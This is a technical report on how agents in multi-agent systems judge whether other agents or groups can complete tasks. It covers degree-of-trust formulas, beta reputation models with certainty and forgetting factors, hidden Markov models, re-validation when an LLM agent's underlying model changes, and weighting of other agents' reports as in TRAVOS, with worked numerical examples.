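# Assessing Trust in the Ability of Agents and Groups to Complete Tasks in Multi-Agent Systems

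## What it means to trust an agent with a task

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in a shared environment and often need one another to get things done. An agent is anything in the system that chooses its own actions, such as a trading program, a delivery robot, a person, or an LLM agent (a program that uses a large language model to decide what to do next). Before an agent passes a task to another agent, it has to judge whether the other can complete it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied that judgement since the 1990s, mostly under the name of trust.

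The trustor is the agent that judges another agent, the trustee, and may then rely on it. A task is a result for the trustee to bring about, often by a deadline. *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) allows either party to be a group. A group, which much of the literature calls a coalition, is any set of agents that someone considers as acting together, even if they have no contract or common plan. For example, two booksellers who have never heard of each other form a group once a customer wonders whether they could fill an order between them.

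The judgement is hardest in open systems, which agents can join and leave as they please. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) explains that these agents belong to different owners with different aims, and that a seller can ship poor goods, take the money, leave, and come back under a new identity. No agent has the bandwidth or computing power to find out everything about its partners, so it acts on partial information. The paper defines trust as a belief that the other party will do what it promises, or will return a favour, even when it could gain by cheating. This definition handles dishonesty better than incompetence, since an honest trustee can still fail because the work is beyond it or because something it needs has run out.

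### Trust, trustworthiness, reputation and reliance

Trust is the trustor's judgement of how trustworthy the trustee is, and this judgement can be too high or too low. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which covers AI agents that delegate to each other and to people, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use the term trust calibration for matching the level of trust to what the trustee can do. They add that a trustor also needs an accurate view of its own abilities, since it might do better to keep the task.

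Neither trust nor trustworthiness makes much sense without a task. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Transitivity in Trust* models trust as a relation among five elements: the trustor X, the trustee Y, the context C, the task τ, and the goal of X that the task serves. A patient can trust a doctor to diagnose an illness but not to repair a car engine. The paper also treats trustworthiness as relative to the trustor. A trustee may work hard for a friend but do the minimum for a stranger, and some trustees perform better because a particular person has shown confidence in them. A trustor that adopts a colleague's good opinion of a trustee may therefore be relying on a judgment that holds only for the colleague.

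Herzig, Lorini and colleagues propose in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation* that reputation has the same content as trust but is held by a group rather than an individual. In practice, a reputation is an assessment built from the experiences of several agents, and each trustor can decide how much weight to give it.

Relying on a trustee is an act that exposes the trustor to loss, which a good opinion alone does not. Trust comes in degrees, but a client either places an order or doesn't. A trustor may also think highly of a trustee but never need to rely on it, or rely on one it doubts because no other is available.

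### Ability, willingness and opportunity

The most influential analysis of what a trustor has to believe comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS*, broke trust down into beliefs and goals, and proposed a "degree of trust" as the basis for deciding whether to delegate. A trustor with a goal, on their view, trusts someone with a task when it holds three kinds of belief:

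- Ability: the trustee has the skill, know-how and internal powers that the task takes.
- Willingness: the trustee intends to do the task and will persist in that intention until the task is done.
- Opportunity: conditions outside the trustee allow the action to succeed.

Herzig and colleagues restate the analysis with the example of a buyer and a seller. The buyer trusts the seller to send a product when the buyer wants to possess it and believes that the seller can send it, that sending it will result in the buyer possessing it, and that the seller intends to send it. Capability and result are separate conditions because, during a postal strike, a seller may be able to post a parcel that never reaches the buyer.

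The distinction between ability and opportunity is less clear than the list suggests. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) treats ability and willingness as internal qualities of the trustee, and only opportunity as external. Herzig and colleagues treat capability as external, and their formal definition makes an agent capable of an action exactly when the action is possible at that moment. A seller who is ill lacks capability under this definition, though most people would say that the seller still knows how to sell. This report follows Castelfranchi and Falcone and uses "ability" to mean what an agent or group can bring about, as distinct from whether it is willing to and whether circumstances allow it.

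### The rare-media repository

*Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (Troquard, 2021) shows how easily a trustor gets this wrong. In its example, independent services offer rare books and recordings through an online repository, and a client wants two original copies of *Robinson Crusoe*. Three services, σ1, σ2 and σ3, each list one copy. The task looks trivial, and an ordinary procedure for combining services places the order with σ1 and σ2.

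Service 1 confirms that its copy is on the way. Service 2 apologises that it cannot fulfil the request. The repository's manager investigates and finds that service 2 has no books in store. Service 2 resells books that it buys at a discount from service 3, which has temporarily stopped trading.

The three listings covered only two books, as far as the story goes. While service 3 was trading, service 1 could have filled the order with either of the others, but services 2 and 3 could not have filled it together because both were offering the same copy. With service 3 closed, no group drawn from the three can deliver two copies. Service 2 may have listed the book in good faith, as many resellers do, and may be as able to find, buy and ship a book as it was a month earlier. By the definitions above, it lacked opportunity, but the client cannot know this from a listing and an apology.

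### The degree of trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone turn the three beliefs into a number. Write C(·) for how credible the trustor finds a belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree of trust that X has in Y for task τ is then

DoT(X, Y, τ) = C(opportunity) × C(ability) × C(willingness)

and, when the trustee is an agent with intentions of its own,

C(willingness) = C(Y intends to do it) × C(Y will persist).

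Suppose that, before ordering, the client estimates service 2's opportunity at 0.8, its ability at 0.9 and its willingness at 0.9. The degree of trust is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. Since no factor exceeds 1, the product cannot exceed the lowest of the three. If any factor is zero, so is the product, so even a highly skilled service gets a degree of trust of zero if its warehouse is empty and it has no opportunity to fill the order.

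The trustor relies on the trustee when DoT exceeds a threshold σ (here a number, not a service). In Falcone and Castelfranchi's example, the threshold is 0.55, so a trust of 0.6 is enough. With that threshold, the client's trust of 0.648 is also enough, and the client orders. For simplicity, they let σ depend only on the trustor's character, so a prudent agent has a high threshold for every task and a reckless agent has a low one. Their earlier paper also caps acceptable damage. If the loss from failure would be intolerable, the trustor declines, however unlikely the failure and however large the possible gain.

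Multiplying the three beliefs requires them to be independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone state as an assumption. This fits poorly with the rest of their analysis, because they also remark that a capable trustee notices problems early and creates opportunities for itself. A well-run bookshop, for instance, is more likely to keep a second supplier. When good qualities tend to occur together, the product is too low. In the client's case, if service 2 had the opportunity only when it also had the ability, the chance of having both would be 0.8 instead of 0.72, and the degree of trust would rise from 0.648 to 0.72. *Transitivity in Trust* drops the multiplication and requires only some function that preserves the order, so that a stronger belief in any factor never lowers trust. This is safer, but it yields no number until someone chooses the function.

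### Why one failure does not identify the cause

Now the apology arrives. Read each of the client's figures as the probability that the factor was present, and assume that delivery happens exactly when all three are. The probability of failure was 1 − 0.648 = 0.352. Given that service 2 did fail, the probability that a particular factor was missing is its earlier probability of being missing, divided by 0.352:

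| Factor | Missing, before the order | Missing, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Ability | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Willingness | 0.10 | 0.28 |

(The last column adds up to more than 1 because several factors can be missing at once.) After the failure, the probability that each factor was missing is about 2.84 times what it was before. Opportunity therefore remains the most likely weak point, by the same margin of two to one. If the client had started out doubting service 2's ability instead, ability would be the most likely weak point after the same apology. The ranking depends entirely on what the client believed before ordering. A success would have been much more informative, since under these assumptions it shows that all three factors were present.

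The client needs to know the cause of the failure before it can decide what to do next. If service 2 is incompetent, the client should switch permanently to another service. If service 2 was unwilling, a better price or a penalty clause might help, and if its supplier is shut, waiting may be best. *Trust Dynamics* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2004) therefore rejects the rule that success always raises trust and failure always lowers it. The trustor must first attribute the outcome to a cause, and a failure it attributes to bad luck need not lower its trust in the trustee.

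The economist Oliver Williamson argued that talk of trust adds nothing to talk of probability and risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. They reply that two trustees with the same overall probability of success can call for different treatment, as when one is excellent but faces a nearly impossible job and the other inspires little confidence but has an easy one. They also say that people may decide differently in the two cases, but this is a claim about human temperament, and Williamson could accept it without changing his view of what a rational agent should do. The argument about treatment is stronger. A trustor needs only the overall probability for a single bet on fixed terms, but it has to judge the trustee and the task separately once it can train the trustee, pay it more, postpone the task or use the same trustee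 again next month.

Language models can apply the terms of this analysis, but how well they assign causes is an open question. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield et al., 2025) gave four models a definition of trust derived from Castelfranchi and Falcone and a series of invented conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. In one, the student runs into difficulties, does not ask for help and misses a second deadline. GPT-4o judged that both were still willing, but that the professor had lost some confidence in the student's competence. That reading is reasonable, but the prompt listed willingness, competence and safety as the things trust depends on and left out opportunity, so it did little to direct the model to the task or the circumstances as possible causes. The study was a pilot and assessed the answers qualitatively, without scores.

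### Past record and present situation

*Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two broad ways a trustor can form beliefs about a trustee. Retrospective trust is based on what the trustee has done before, either in dealings with the trustor or in dealings that other agents report. Prospective trust is based on a description of the present situation and what the trustee could do in it. The paper reserves the term "actual trust" for a kind of prospective trust that the trustor verifies. It gives the example of an autonomous delivery vehicle that has an accurate record of good performance but will not complete its next trip because its battery is nearly flat.

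Service 2 is in much the same position. Suppose it had delivered its last fifty orders, all through service 3. Those deliveries would be good evidence of its general disposition to deliver, but no evidence of whether service 3 is open today. A client with a correct model of the supply chain would know that the order must fail, even if it had never dealt with any of the three services.

However, someone has to supply that model and keep it correct. In the repository example, the decisive facts came out only in an enquiry held after the order had failed. Troquard notes that formal models of what agents can do start from a designer's prior and unambiguous knowledge of how the agents interact, whereas in looser societies people mostly discover abilities from experience. Willingness is a particular problem for the forward-looking approach because a description of the available actions shows what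 a trustee could do but not what it will choose. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that finding out an agent's true intentions remains an unsolved problem. Past behaviour gives some evidence of willingness, but it also reflects ability and opportunity, as the failed order illustrates. They suggest using the record of past behaviour to narrow the list of candidates, then checking the present situation to choose among those that remain.

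## Estimating ability from an agent's own record

A trustor can estimate a trustee's ability from their past dealings. The simplest record is the evidence pair ⟨r, s⟩, where r is the number of tasks the trustee completed and s is the number it failed. The ratio r/(r + s) is a poor estimate of the probability that the trustee will complete its next task, because a bookseller that had delivered one book out of one would have a probability of 1 of delivering the next.

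### The beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, get the probability from Bayesian statistics. Their method takes its name from the beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1. It assumes that the trustee has a fixed but unknown probability x of completing a task, and that one outcome does not influence the next. The estimate then follows in four steps:

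1. Before any evidence, every value of x is equally plausible. The curve that shows how plausible each value is (the prior density) is therefore flat: f(x) = 1.
2. If the true probability is x, the chance of r successes and s failures is x^r(1 − x)^s, multiplied by the number of orders in which they could have come.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this chance and rescales the result so that the area under the curve is 1. The number of orders cancels, which leaves f(x) = x^r(1 − x)^s / ∫₀¹ y^r(1 − y)^s dy.
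4. The estimate is the mean of this curve. The integral in step 3 equals r! s! / (r + s + 1)!, and with one more success it equals (r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)!. Dividing the second by the first gives (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

In effect, the trustor adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An untried trustee gets 0.5, one with one success out of one gets 0.67, and one with seven out of eight gets 0.8. The imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate. Updating takes very little computation, since the trustor only adds 1 to r or to s.

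Trustees with records ⟨6, 2⟩ and ⟨69, 29⟩ both get an estimate of 0.70 (7/10 and 70/100). However, two more failures would lower the first estimate to 0.58 and the second only to 0.69. A trustor that keeps only the estimate cannot tell how much evidence supports it, so it needs a second number to measure that.

### Certainty

Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, take the flat curve as the picture of complete ignorance, and measure how far the evidence has moved the curve away from it:

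c(r, s) = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(x) − 1| dx

Both curves enclose an area of 1, so the new curve gains as much area above the flat line as it loses below it. The factor ½ avoids counting the same shift twice and keeps certainty between 0 and 1. For example, after a single success the curve is f(x) = 2x, which is above the flat line when x is greater than 0.5. The region between them there is a triangle with base 0.5 and height 1, so the certainty is 0.25.

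Wang and Singh then convert the evidence into three weights that add up to 1. With α = r/(r + s), the observed success rate, they are:

- belief = α × c
- disbelief = (1 − α) × c
- uncertainty = 1 − c

For the two trustees with the same estimate, the formulas give these rounded values:

| Evidence | Estimate | α | Certainty | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨6, 2⟩ | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
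| ⟨69, 29⟩ | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Belief is low both when the trustee has done badly and when the trustor has seen very little, so it is not the probability of success. The other two weights show which is the case. Wang and Singh use the raw rate α instead of the estimate because a trustor that gives less weight to old or second-hand evidence can end up with a total of less than one observation. The two imaginary outcomes in the estimate would then outweigh the actual evidence. They also prove that each triple of weights corresponds to exactly one evidence pair, which matters when agents exchange and combine reports.

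The three weights come from earlier work by Audun Jøsang, who defined certainty as t/(t + 1), where t = r + s is the number of observations. This formula ignores whether the observations agree. Wang and Singh compare the two definitions for four observations:

| Evidence | Certainty (Wang and Singh) | Certainty (Jøsang) |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨0, 4⟩ | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| ⟨1, 3⟩ | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| ⟨2, 2⟩ | 0.29 | 0.80 |
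| ⟨3, 1⟩ | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| ⟨4, 0⟩ | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The shapes of the two columns can be compared, although Wang and Singh warn that the absolute values cannot. Both dip in the middle because four observations estimate a rate near 0 or 1 more precisely than a rate near one half.

Two theorems generalize the pattern. Certainty rises with the number of observations when the success rate α is fixed, and for a fixed number of observations it is lowest at α = 0.5 and rises towards either extreme. The proofs assume the flat prior and that each outcome is either good or bad. Wang and Singh conjecture that the results also hold for other well-behaved priors. More evidence can still lower certainty if the success rate changes. By their formula, ten failures in a row give a certainty of 0.72, and ten successes after that bring it down to 0.56.

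Certainty about a trustee's success rate is also different from certainty about its next task. If a trustee succeeds half the time, the certainty of its estimated rate will be close to 1 after a thousand observations, but it will still be as likely to fail the next task as to complete it.

Wang and Singh tested their method on the ratings of five Amazon sellers of one film soundtrack, predicting each rating from those before it. For all five sellers, the method's average error was lower than that of the running average Amazon displayed. On a scale of one to five stars, the average errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 for the method and from 0.14 to 0.50 for Amazon's average. The sample was small, and most of the customers were satisfied. They also scored the predicted ratings, not the certainty values, so the test supports the certainty measure only indirectly.

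### Forgetting old evidence

The beta model keeps only the total numbers of successes and failures, so a trustee with ten failures followed by ten successes gets an estimate of 0.5. That would be sensible if the outcomes had come in random order, but it is far too low if the trustee has learned to do the task or has replaced a bad supplier.

Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the trustor multiplies both totals by λ:

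r ← λr + 1 and s ← λs after a success
r ← λr and s ← λs + 1 after a failure

With λ = 1 the trustor forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it remembers only the last outcome. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) works through a case with λ = 0.5. After five successes, r is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 = 1.94 and s is 0, so the estimate is 2.94/3.94 = 0.75. A failure then halves r to 0.97 and sets s to 1, and the estimate drops to 1.97/3.97, just under 0.5. With no forgetting, the same failure would have lowered the estimate only from 0.86 to 0.75.

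Discounting old outcomes makes the estimate responsive, but it also limits how much evidence the trustor can accumulate. The total weight of past outcomes cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 for λ = 0.5 and 10 for λ = 0.9. A trustor that uses λ = 0.9 therefore treats a thousand straight successes like ten. Its estimate cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, nor its certainty by Wang and Singh's formula above 0.72.

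Whether the benefit of forgetting outweighs this drawback depends on how the trustee changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues derived an exact formula for the long-run error, defined as the expected squared difference between the trustee's true probability of success on the next task and the estimate. They applied it to an artificial trustee with four internal states, whose success probabilities are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. After each task, the trustee stays in its current state with probability p or else moves to one of the other three at random.

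When p was below 0.5, forgetting made the estimate worse. The trustee changed state so often that its latest outcomes gave little guidance, and its long-run average was the best estimate. When p was 1, forgetting didn't help because the trustee never changed state. Forgetting helped when p was between 0.5 and 1 and the trustee changed state only rarely. In that range the best λ depended on p, and for p above 0.9 the error was very sensitive to the choice of λ. One rule of thumb in the literature sets λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the trustee's behaviour stays constant, but ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that nobody gives a way to estimate m.

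### Modelling the changes themselves

*Assessing Trust in the Ability of Agents and Groups to Complete Tasks in Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a hidden Markov model as the more principled approach. The model has a set of states, a starting probability for each state, a table of probabilities for moving between states, and a probability of success in each state. The trustor sees only successes and failures, and has to infer the state from them.

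Service 2 in the rare-media repository, the reseller that depends on another service for its stock, shows how this works. Suppose that it fills 95% of orders while its supplier is open and 5% while its supplier is closed. Between orders, an open supplier closes with probability 0.01 and a closed one reopens with probability 0.1. After fifty successes, a client sees two failures in a row. Three methods give these estimates of success on the next order:

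| Method | After 50 successes | After 1 failure | After 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

An open supplier still fails on 5% of orders, so one failure could easily be bad luck, and the client puts the probability that the supplier will be open for the next order at 0.84. Two failures in a row are much less likely to be bad luck, so the probability falls to 0.29. The forgetting factor cannot produce this sudden drop because it responds to every failure in the same gradual way.

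The example gives the hidden Markov model an advantage by supplying the correct probabilities. A real trustor has to learn them, usually with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which adjusts the estimates step by step to make the observed sequence more probable. A later thesis, *Probabilistic trust models in network security* (ElSalamouny, 2011), compared a learned two-state model with the beta model plus forgetting. Each method used sequences of 200 outcomes from the same four-state trustee as before, and the errors were averaged over 10,000 simulated sequences.

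The hidden Markov model did better than forgetting factors when the trustee changed state often. For more stable trustees, it did better than most forgetting factors but slightly worse than the best ones. A trustor has no formal way to find those without already knowing how the trustee behaves. Both methods reached zero error for a trustee that never changed. The model also needs long sequences. ElSalamouny shows that several trustors who deal with the trustee equally often can pool their sequences, but few clients have placed close to 200 orders with one bookseller.

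### A forgetting factor that tunes itself

Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, keep the forgetting factor but let the data set it. The trustor treats its own record as a forecast of the next batch of outcomes and then scores the forecast. Let ⟨r, s⟩ be the record, m = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) the estimate from it, and α the success rate in the new batch. The score is

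q = 1 − √[(α − m)² + m(1 − m)/(r + s + 3)]

The first term under the root is the squared error of the estimate, and the second is the spread of the curve around it. A good score raises the weight the trustor gives to the past, and a bad score lowers it. Each score affects this weight more when both the record and the new batch have high certainty.

For example, a trustee might have a record of ⟨40, 10⟩. If it succeeds on 80% of the next batch, the forecast scores 0.94. If it succeeds on only 50%, the forecast still scores 0.71. A client would notice such a fall, but the past record would still carry much of its weight.

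Wang and colleagues simulated a client that judged a provider from batches of 50 transactions. They used six kinds of provider:

- one that gave good service 90% of the time
- one that switched between good and bad every two steps
- one that behaved well for the first half of the run and badly for the second, like a fraudster who first builds a reputation
- one that was completely random
- two whose quality drifted from its most recent values

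For the provider that was good 90% of the time, the self-tuning method predicted better than any fixed factor. For the fraudster and the two drifting providers, a fixed factor with fast forgetting predicted better, though it left the client with less evidence and lower certainty. No method could predict the provider that kept switching, and errors stayed near 0.5. The self-tuning method gave low certainty for the unpredictable providers, and its certainty fell sharply when the fraudster turned bad, so a cautious client would have had a warning.

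They also predicted the ratings of five Amazon sellers, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the self-tuning method's average error was 0.34, against 0.35 for the best fixed factor, 0.82. The difference is negligible, but the self-tuning method has the practical advantage of not needing a search for the right factor. They found 0.82 by trying many values on the same data. One star is worth 0.25 on this scale, so both methods missed by more than a star on average.

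### What a count leaves out

Every method so far takes a list of successes and failures as input, and this list omits much of what a trustor wants to know.

**Task difficulty** is the most obvious omission. Imagine two booksellers with a hundred orders each:

| | Common books | Rare books | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 86 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Seller B | 20 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 68 of 100 |

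Seller B is better at both kinds of order, yet the beta model scores it at 0.68 and seller A at 0.89. More data of the same kind would only make the trustor more confident in the wrong ranking. Keeping a separate record for each skill helps, but leaves fewer observations in each record.

Jøsang and Ismail let the trustor weight each outcome by the value of the transaction, which corrects for stakes but not for difficulty. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. Weighting by value would have reduced the influence of any cheap sales on those ratings, but it could not have shown what the men would do once cheating paid well.

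Luck especially distorts short records. A trustee that succeeds half the time has a one in sixteen chance of completing its first four tasks, after which the beta model gives it an estimate of 0.83. A client that looks through sixteen such trustees should expect to find one with a perfect record, and will probably pick that one. The estimate does not account for this search. The same luck can also affect many outcomes. If service 2 filled fifty orders through one supplier that happened to stay open, the formula counts them as fifty independent trials, even though they all depended on that supplier.

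Totals of successes and failures don't represent partial success well. Jøsang and Ismail let a trustor record a half-satisfactory job as half a success and half a failure. An erratic trustee whose five jobs are graded 0, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 1 then has the same totals as a consistently mediocre one whose five jobs are all graded 0.56. Ben-Naim and Prade, in *Evaluating Trustworthiness from Past Performances*, instead summarise grades as an interval, partly because real trustors often have too few observations for statistics.

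Their method starts with the range from the lowest grade to the highest and moves an end inwards when the other grades outweigh it. The interval runs from 0.13 to 1 for the erratic trustee and shrinks to the single point 0.56 for the mediocre one. The trustor can see the spread at a glance but cannot tell from the interval how probable a good result is.

**The reason for a failure** is also missing, because inability and unwillingness both add 1 to s. Wang and colleagues assume that a trustee treats everyone the same way and does not respond to rewards or penalties. This assumption is wrong for a trustee that works only if it is paid enough.

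A hidden Markov model can partly separate the causes of failure. In ElSalamouny's example, a networked service may be compromised by an attacker, overloaded, both or neither. Between one interaction and the next, a compromised service recovers with probability 0.5 and an overloaded one with probability 0.7. Either problem can make the service stop responding. With enough data, a trustor might distinguish the two kinds of failure by how long they last, but it would still need other information, such as a security report, to know which kind was due to the attack.

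### When the underlying model is replaced

LLM agents can change more abruptly. An agent's owner, or the company that supplies its language model, can replace the model that chooses its actions while the agent keeps its name, instructions and place in the system. The evidence pair then describes how the trustee performed with the old model, which may not reflect its current ability.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts the older beta reputation system to language models that negotiate with each other repeatedly. After each round, the model reads the public transcript and counts events such as broken commitments, and ordinary code turns the counts into trust scores. The code prevents arithmetic errors in the scores, but the model can still miscount events. The formula doesn't account for the trustee's version, so when the trustee is updated, its old counts carry over unless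 someone intervenes.

A trustor may not know that the model behind an agent has changed. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), a paper on auditing LLM agents, reports a case from its own test system. On 10 September 2026, a provider retired the model V4 Flash and began sending requests for that name to a successor, with no change visible to the caller. A log that contained only the model's name would have shown one continuous record for two different models. The paper recommends logging the identifier of the model actually served in every round, which helps only if the provider reports it accurately.

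Gradual forgetting adapts slowly to such a switch. With λ = 0.9, outcomes from the old model still have 35% of their original weight after the new one has completed ten tasks. A hidden Markov model does no better at first, because the new model may not resemble any of the states it has learned.

Several proposals from 2026 therefore discard old evidence as soon as the agent changes. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) expires earlier evidence and requires a new validation when the model behind an unchanged advertisement changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) also suspends the agent until it passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives each assessment an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it early. The list includes any change of model or surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. It also includes new access rights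 and new routes for delegating work, which is sensible because an agent with different tools can fail in new ways even if its model is the same.

Discarding the old version's whole record is the safe choice when failure would do serious harm, but it wastes information if the new version resembles the old. A record of ⟨69, 29⟩ becomes ⟨0, 0⟩, which returns the estimate to 0.5 and the certainty to 0, even if the replacement is a minor update that made the agent better. A trustor could instead keep a fraction of the record, such as one tenth. The record then becomes ⟨6.9, 2.9⟩, which gives an estimate of 0.67 that new outcomes can quickly change. The right fraction depends on how similar the two versions are at the task in question, which the trustor has to test.

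*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), on industrial control, recommends replaying a fixed set of recorded faults at every update. A separate program checks whether each response is acceptable, so the new model may word its answers differently as long as they work. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) first runs the same agent several times with the same model to measure how much its behaviour varies, and attributes only larger differences to the new model.

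The baseline matters because scores vary considerably by chance. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and the outcomes are independent, its score on a set of fifty will typically vary by about three from run to run. A score of 37 from a new model, where the old one averaged 40, is therefore not clear evidence of a decline. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes more than a hundred test tasks, and many trustors will not have collected that many before the next version arrives.

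## Using reports from other agents and claims by the agent itself

A client that has never dealt with a bookseller has the evidence pair ⟨0, 0⟩, and its estimate of 0.5 reflects only a lack of evidence. In a large open system, most agents have no direct experience with most others. The client can ask other clients, who may have placed hundreds of orders with the same bookseller, and it can also ask the bookseller itself.

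If reports were reliable, the client could add the reported successes and failures to its own. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) point out in *TRAVOS* that this works as well as first-hand experience if the trustee treats everyone alike, the reporters tell the truth, and everyone agrees on what counts as a success. In practice, a bookseller may serve its largest customers first, and a reporter may be the bookseller's competitor. Several honest reports can also depend on the same hidden fact, such as service 2's reliance on service 3 in the rare-media repository.

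### Discounting and combining reports

In an example from Wang and Singh, Jon is considering a service provider, Charlie, and asks Alice and Bob about their experience with Charlie. Alice has had eight good transactions with Charlie and two bad ones, and Bob has had one good and four bad. Each uses the certainty formula to convert this record into a triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and sends the triple to Jon. Jon also holds a triple for each reporter, with a belief of 0.2 in Alice and 0.9 in Bob.

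Jon multiplies the belief and disbelief in each report by his belief in the reporter, and moves what is left over to uncertainty. He then converts each discounted triple back into an evidence pair:

| | Alice's report | Bob's report |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions with Charlie | ⟨8, 2⟩ | ⟨1, 4⟩ |
| Report as a triple | ⟨0.42, 0.10, 0.48⟩ | ⟨0.08, 0.33, 0.59⟩ |
| Jon's belief in the reporter | 0.2 | 0.9 |
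| Discounted triple | ⟨0.084, 0.020, 0.896⟩ | ⟨0.072, 0.297, 0.631⟩ |
| Discounted evidence | ⟨0.43, 0.11⟩ | ⟨0.78, 3.13⟩ |

The two evidence pairs add up to ⟨1.21, 3.24⟩, which converts to a final triple of about ⟨0.10, 0.26, 0.65⟩. Jon leans towards distrusting Charlie, as Bob does, but remains very unsure. The conversion to evidence pairs is necessary because degrees of belief can't be added up the way observations can.

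Cutting the certainty of Alice's report to a fifth removes about 95% of its evidence, so her ten transactions count as about half of one. The loss is this large because certainty rises quickly with the first few observations and slowly after that. *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks* (Hang, Wang and Singh, 2008) instead discounts the number of observations. Under this rule, Alice's report becomes ⟨1.6, 0.4⟩ and Bob's becomes ⟨0.9, 3.6⟩, for a total of ⟨2.5, 4.0⟩. The beta model's estimate for Charlie is then 0.41, compared with 0.34 under the first rule.

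Reports that pass through intermediaries can also reach the trustor more than once. In an example from Hang and colleagues, one witness has the record ⟨50, 5⟩ and another has ⟨20, 0⟩, so together they have observed ⟨70, 5⟩. The first witness's report arrives by three routes, in which the trustor's belief is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Adding up all the routes, weighted by belief, counts that record twice and gives a total of ⟨118, 10⟩, more than the two witnesses observed. Hang and colleagues propose keeping only the most trusted route to each witness, which gives ⟨58, 4⟩ here. To do this, the trustor must know where each report originated.

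### TRAVOS: learning how accurate each reporter is

The example takes Jon's belief in Alice and Bob as given, whereas a trustor using TRAVOS calculates its belief from experience. The trustor first uses the beta model to estimate the success rate from its own record, then calculates the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of that estimate. It asks other agents for reports only if this probability is too low, because reports take time and can be misleading.

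For each report, the trustor looks at what happened after similar reports from the same agent:

1. It converts the report into an estimate and notes which of five equal bins the estimate falls into (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on).
2. It collects the outcomes of its own past dealings, with any trustee, that followed a report from this agent in the same bin.
3. It draws the beta curve for those outcomes. The share of the area that lies inside the bin is the reporter's accuracy, ρ.
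4. It moves the report towards the flat curve of complete ignorance, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. The new mean is 0.5 + ρ(mean − 0.5), and the new standard deviation is 0.289 + ρ(standard deviation − 0.289).
5. It finds the evidence pair that matches the new mean and standard deviation, and adds that pair to the total.

*Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006) gives an example in which a buyer needs a supplier of web content. One candidate has completed all three of its jobs for the buyer, which gives a trust estimate of 0.80, but the buyer wants more evidence and asks three other agents. If the buyer took their reports at face value, the estimate would fall to 0.32 and the buyer would choose another supplier, which it rates at 0.61. But the most negative report comes from the candidate's rival. The rival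 had given reports in the same low range before fifteen earlier transactions, eleven of which succeeded.

| Reporter | Report | Accuracy ρ | Evidence after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival | ⟨15, 46⟩ | 0.005 | ⟨0.01, 0.01⟩ |
| Second agent | ⟨4, 1⟩ | 0.78 | ⟨2.52, 0.76⟩ |
| Third agent | ⟨3, 0⟩ | 0.74 | ⟨2.06, 0.18⟩ |

The shrunken reports give an estimate of 0.74, and the buyer chooses the candidate after all. Adding its own three successes would raise the estimate to 0.82. The 61 transactions that the rival claimed now have almost no weight.

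The buyer doesn't need to know why a report was misleading. If a supplier treats the reporter worse than it treats the buyer, TRAVOS gives the reporter's honest reports less weight, just as it would lies. If success is likely when a rival predicts failure, TRAVOS could reverse the rival's reports, but it ignores them and so wastes some information.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market against a version of the beta reputation system that ignores reports far from the average. The market had 101 providers, with success probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A consumer with no experience of any provider had to estimate all 101 probabilities from the reports of twenty agents. Accurate reporters passed on their true records, noisy ones added random error, and liars reported one minus their true estimate. The researchers tested groups in which all, half or none of the reporters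 were accurate, with 50 runs for each group. The benchmark was a consumer that always answers 0.5, which has an average error of about 0.25 in this market.

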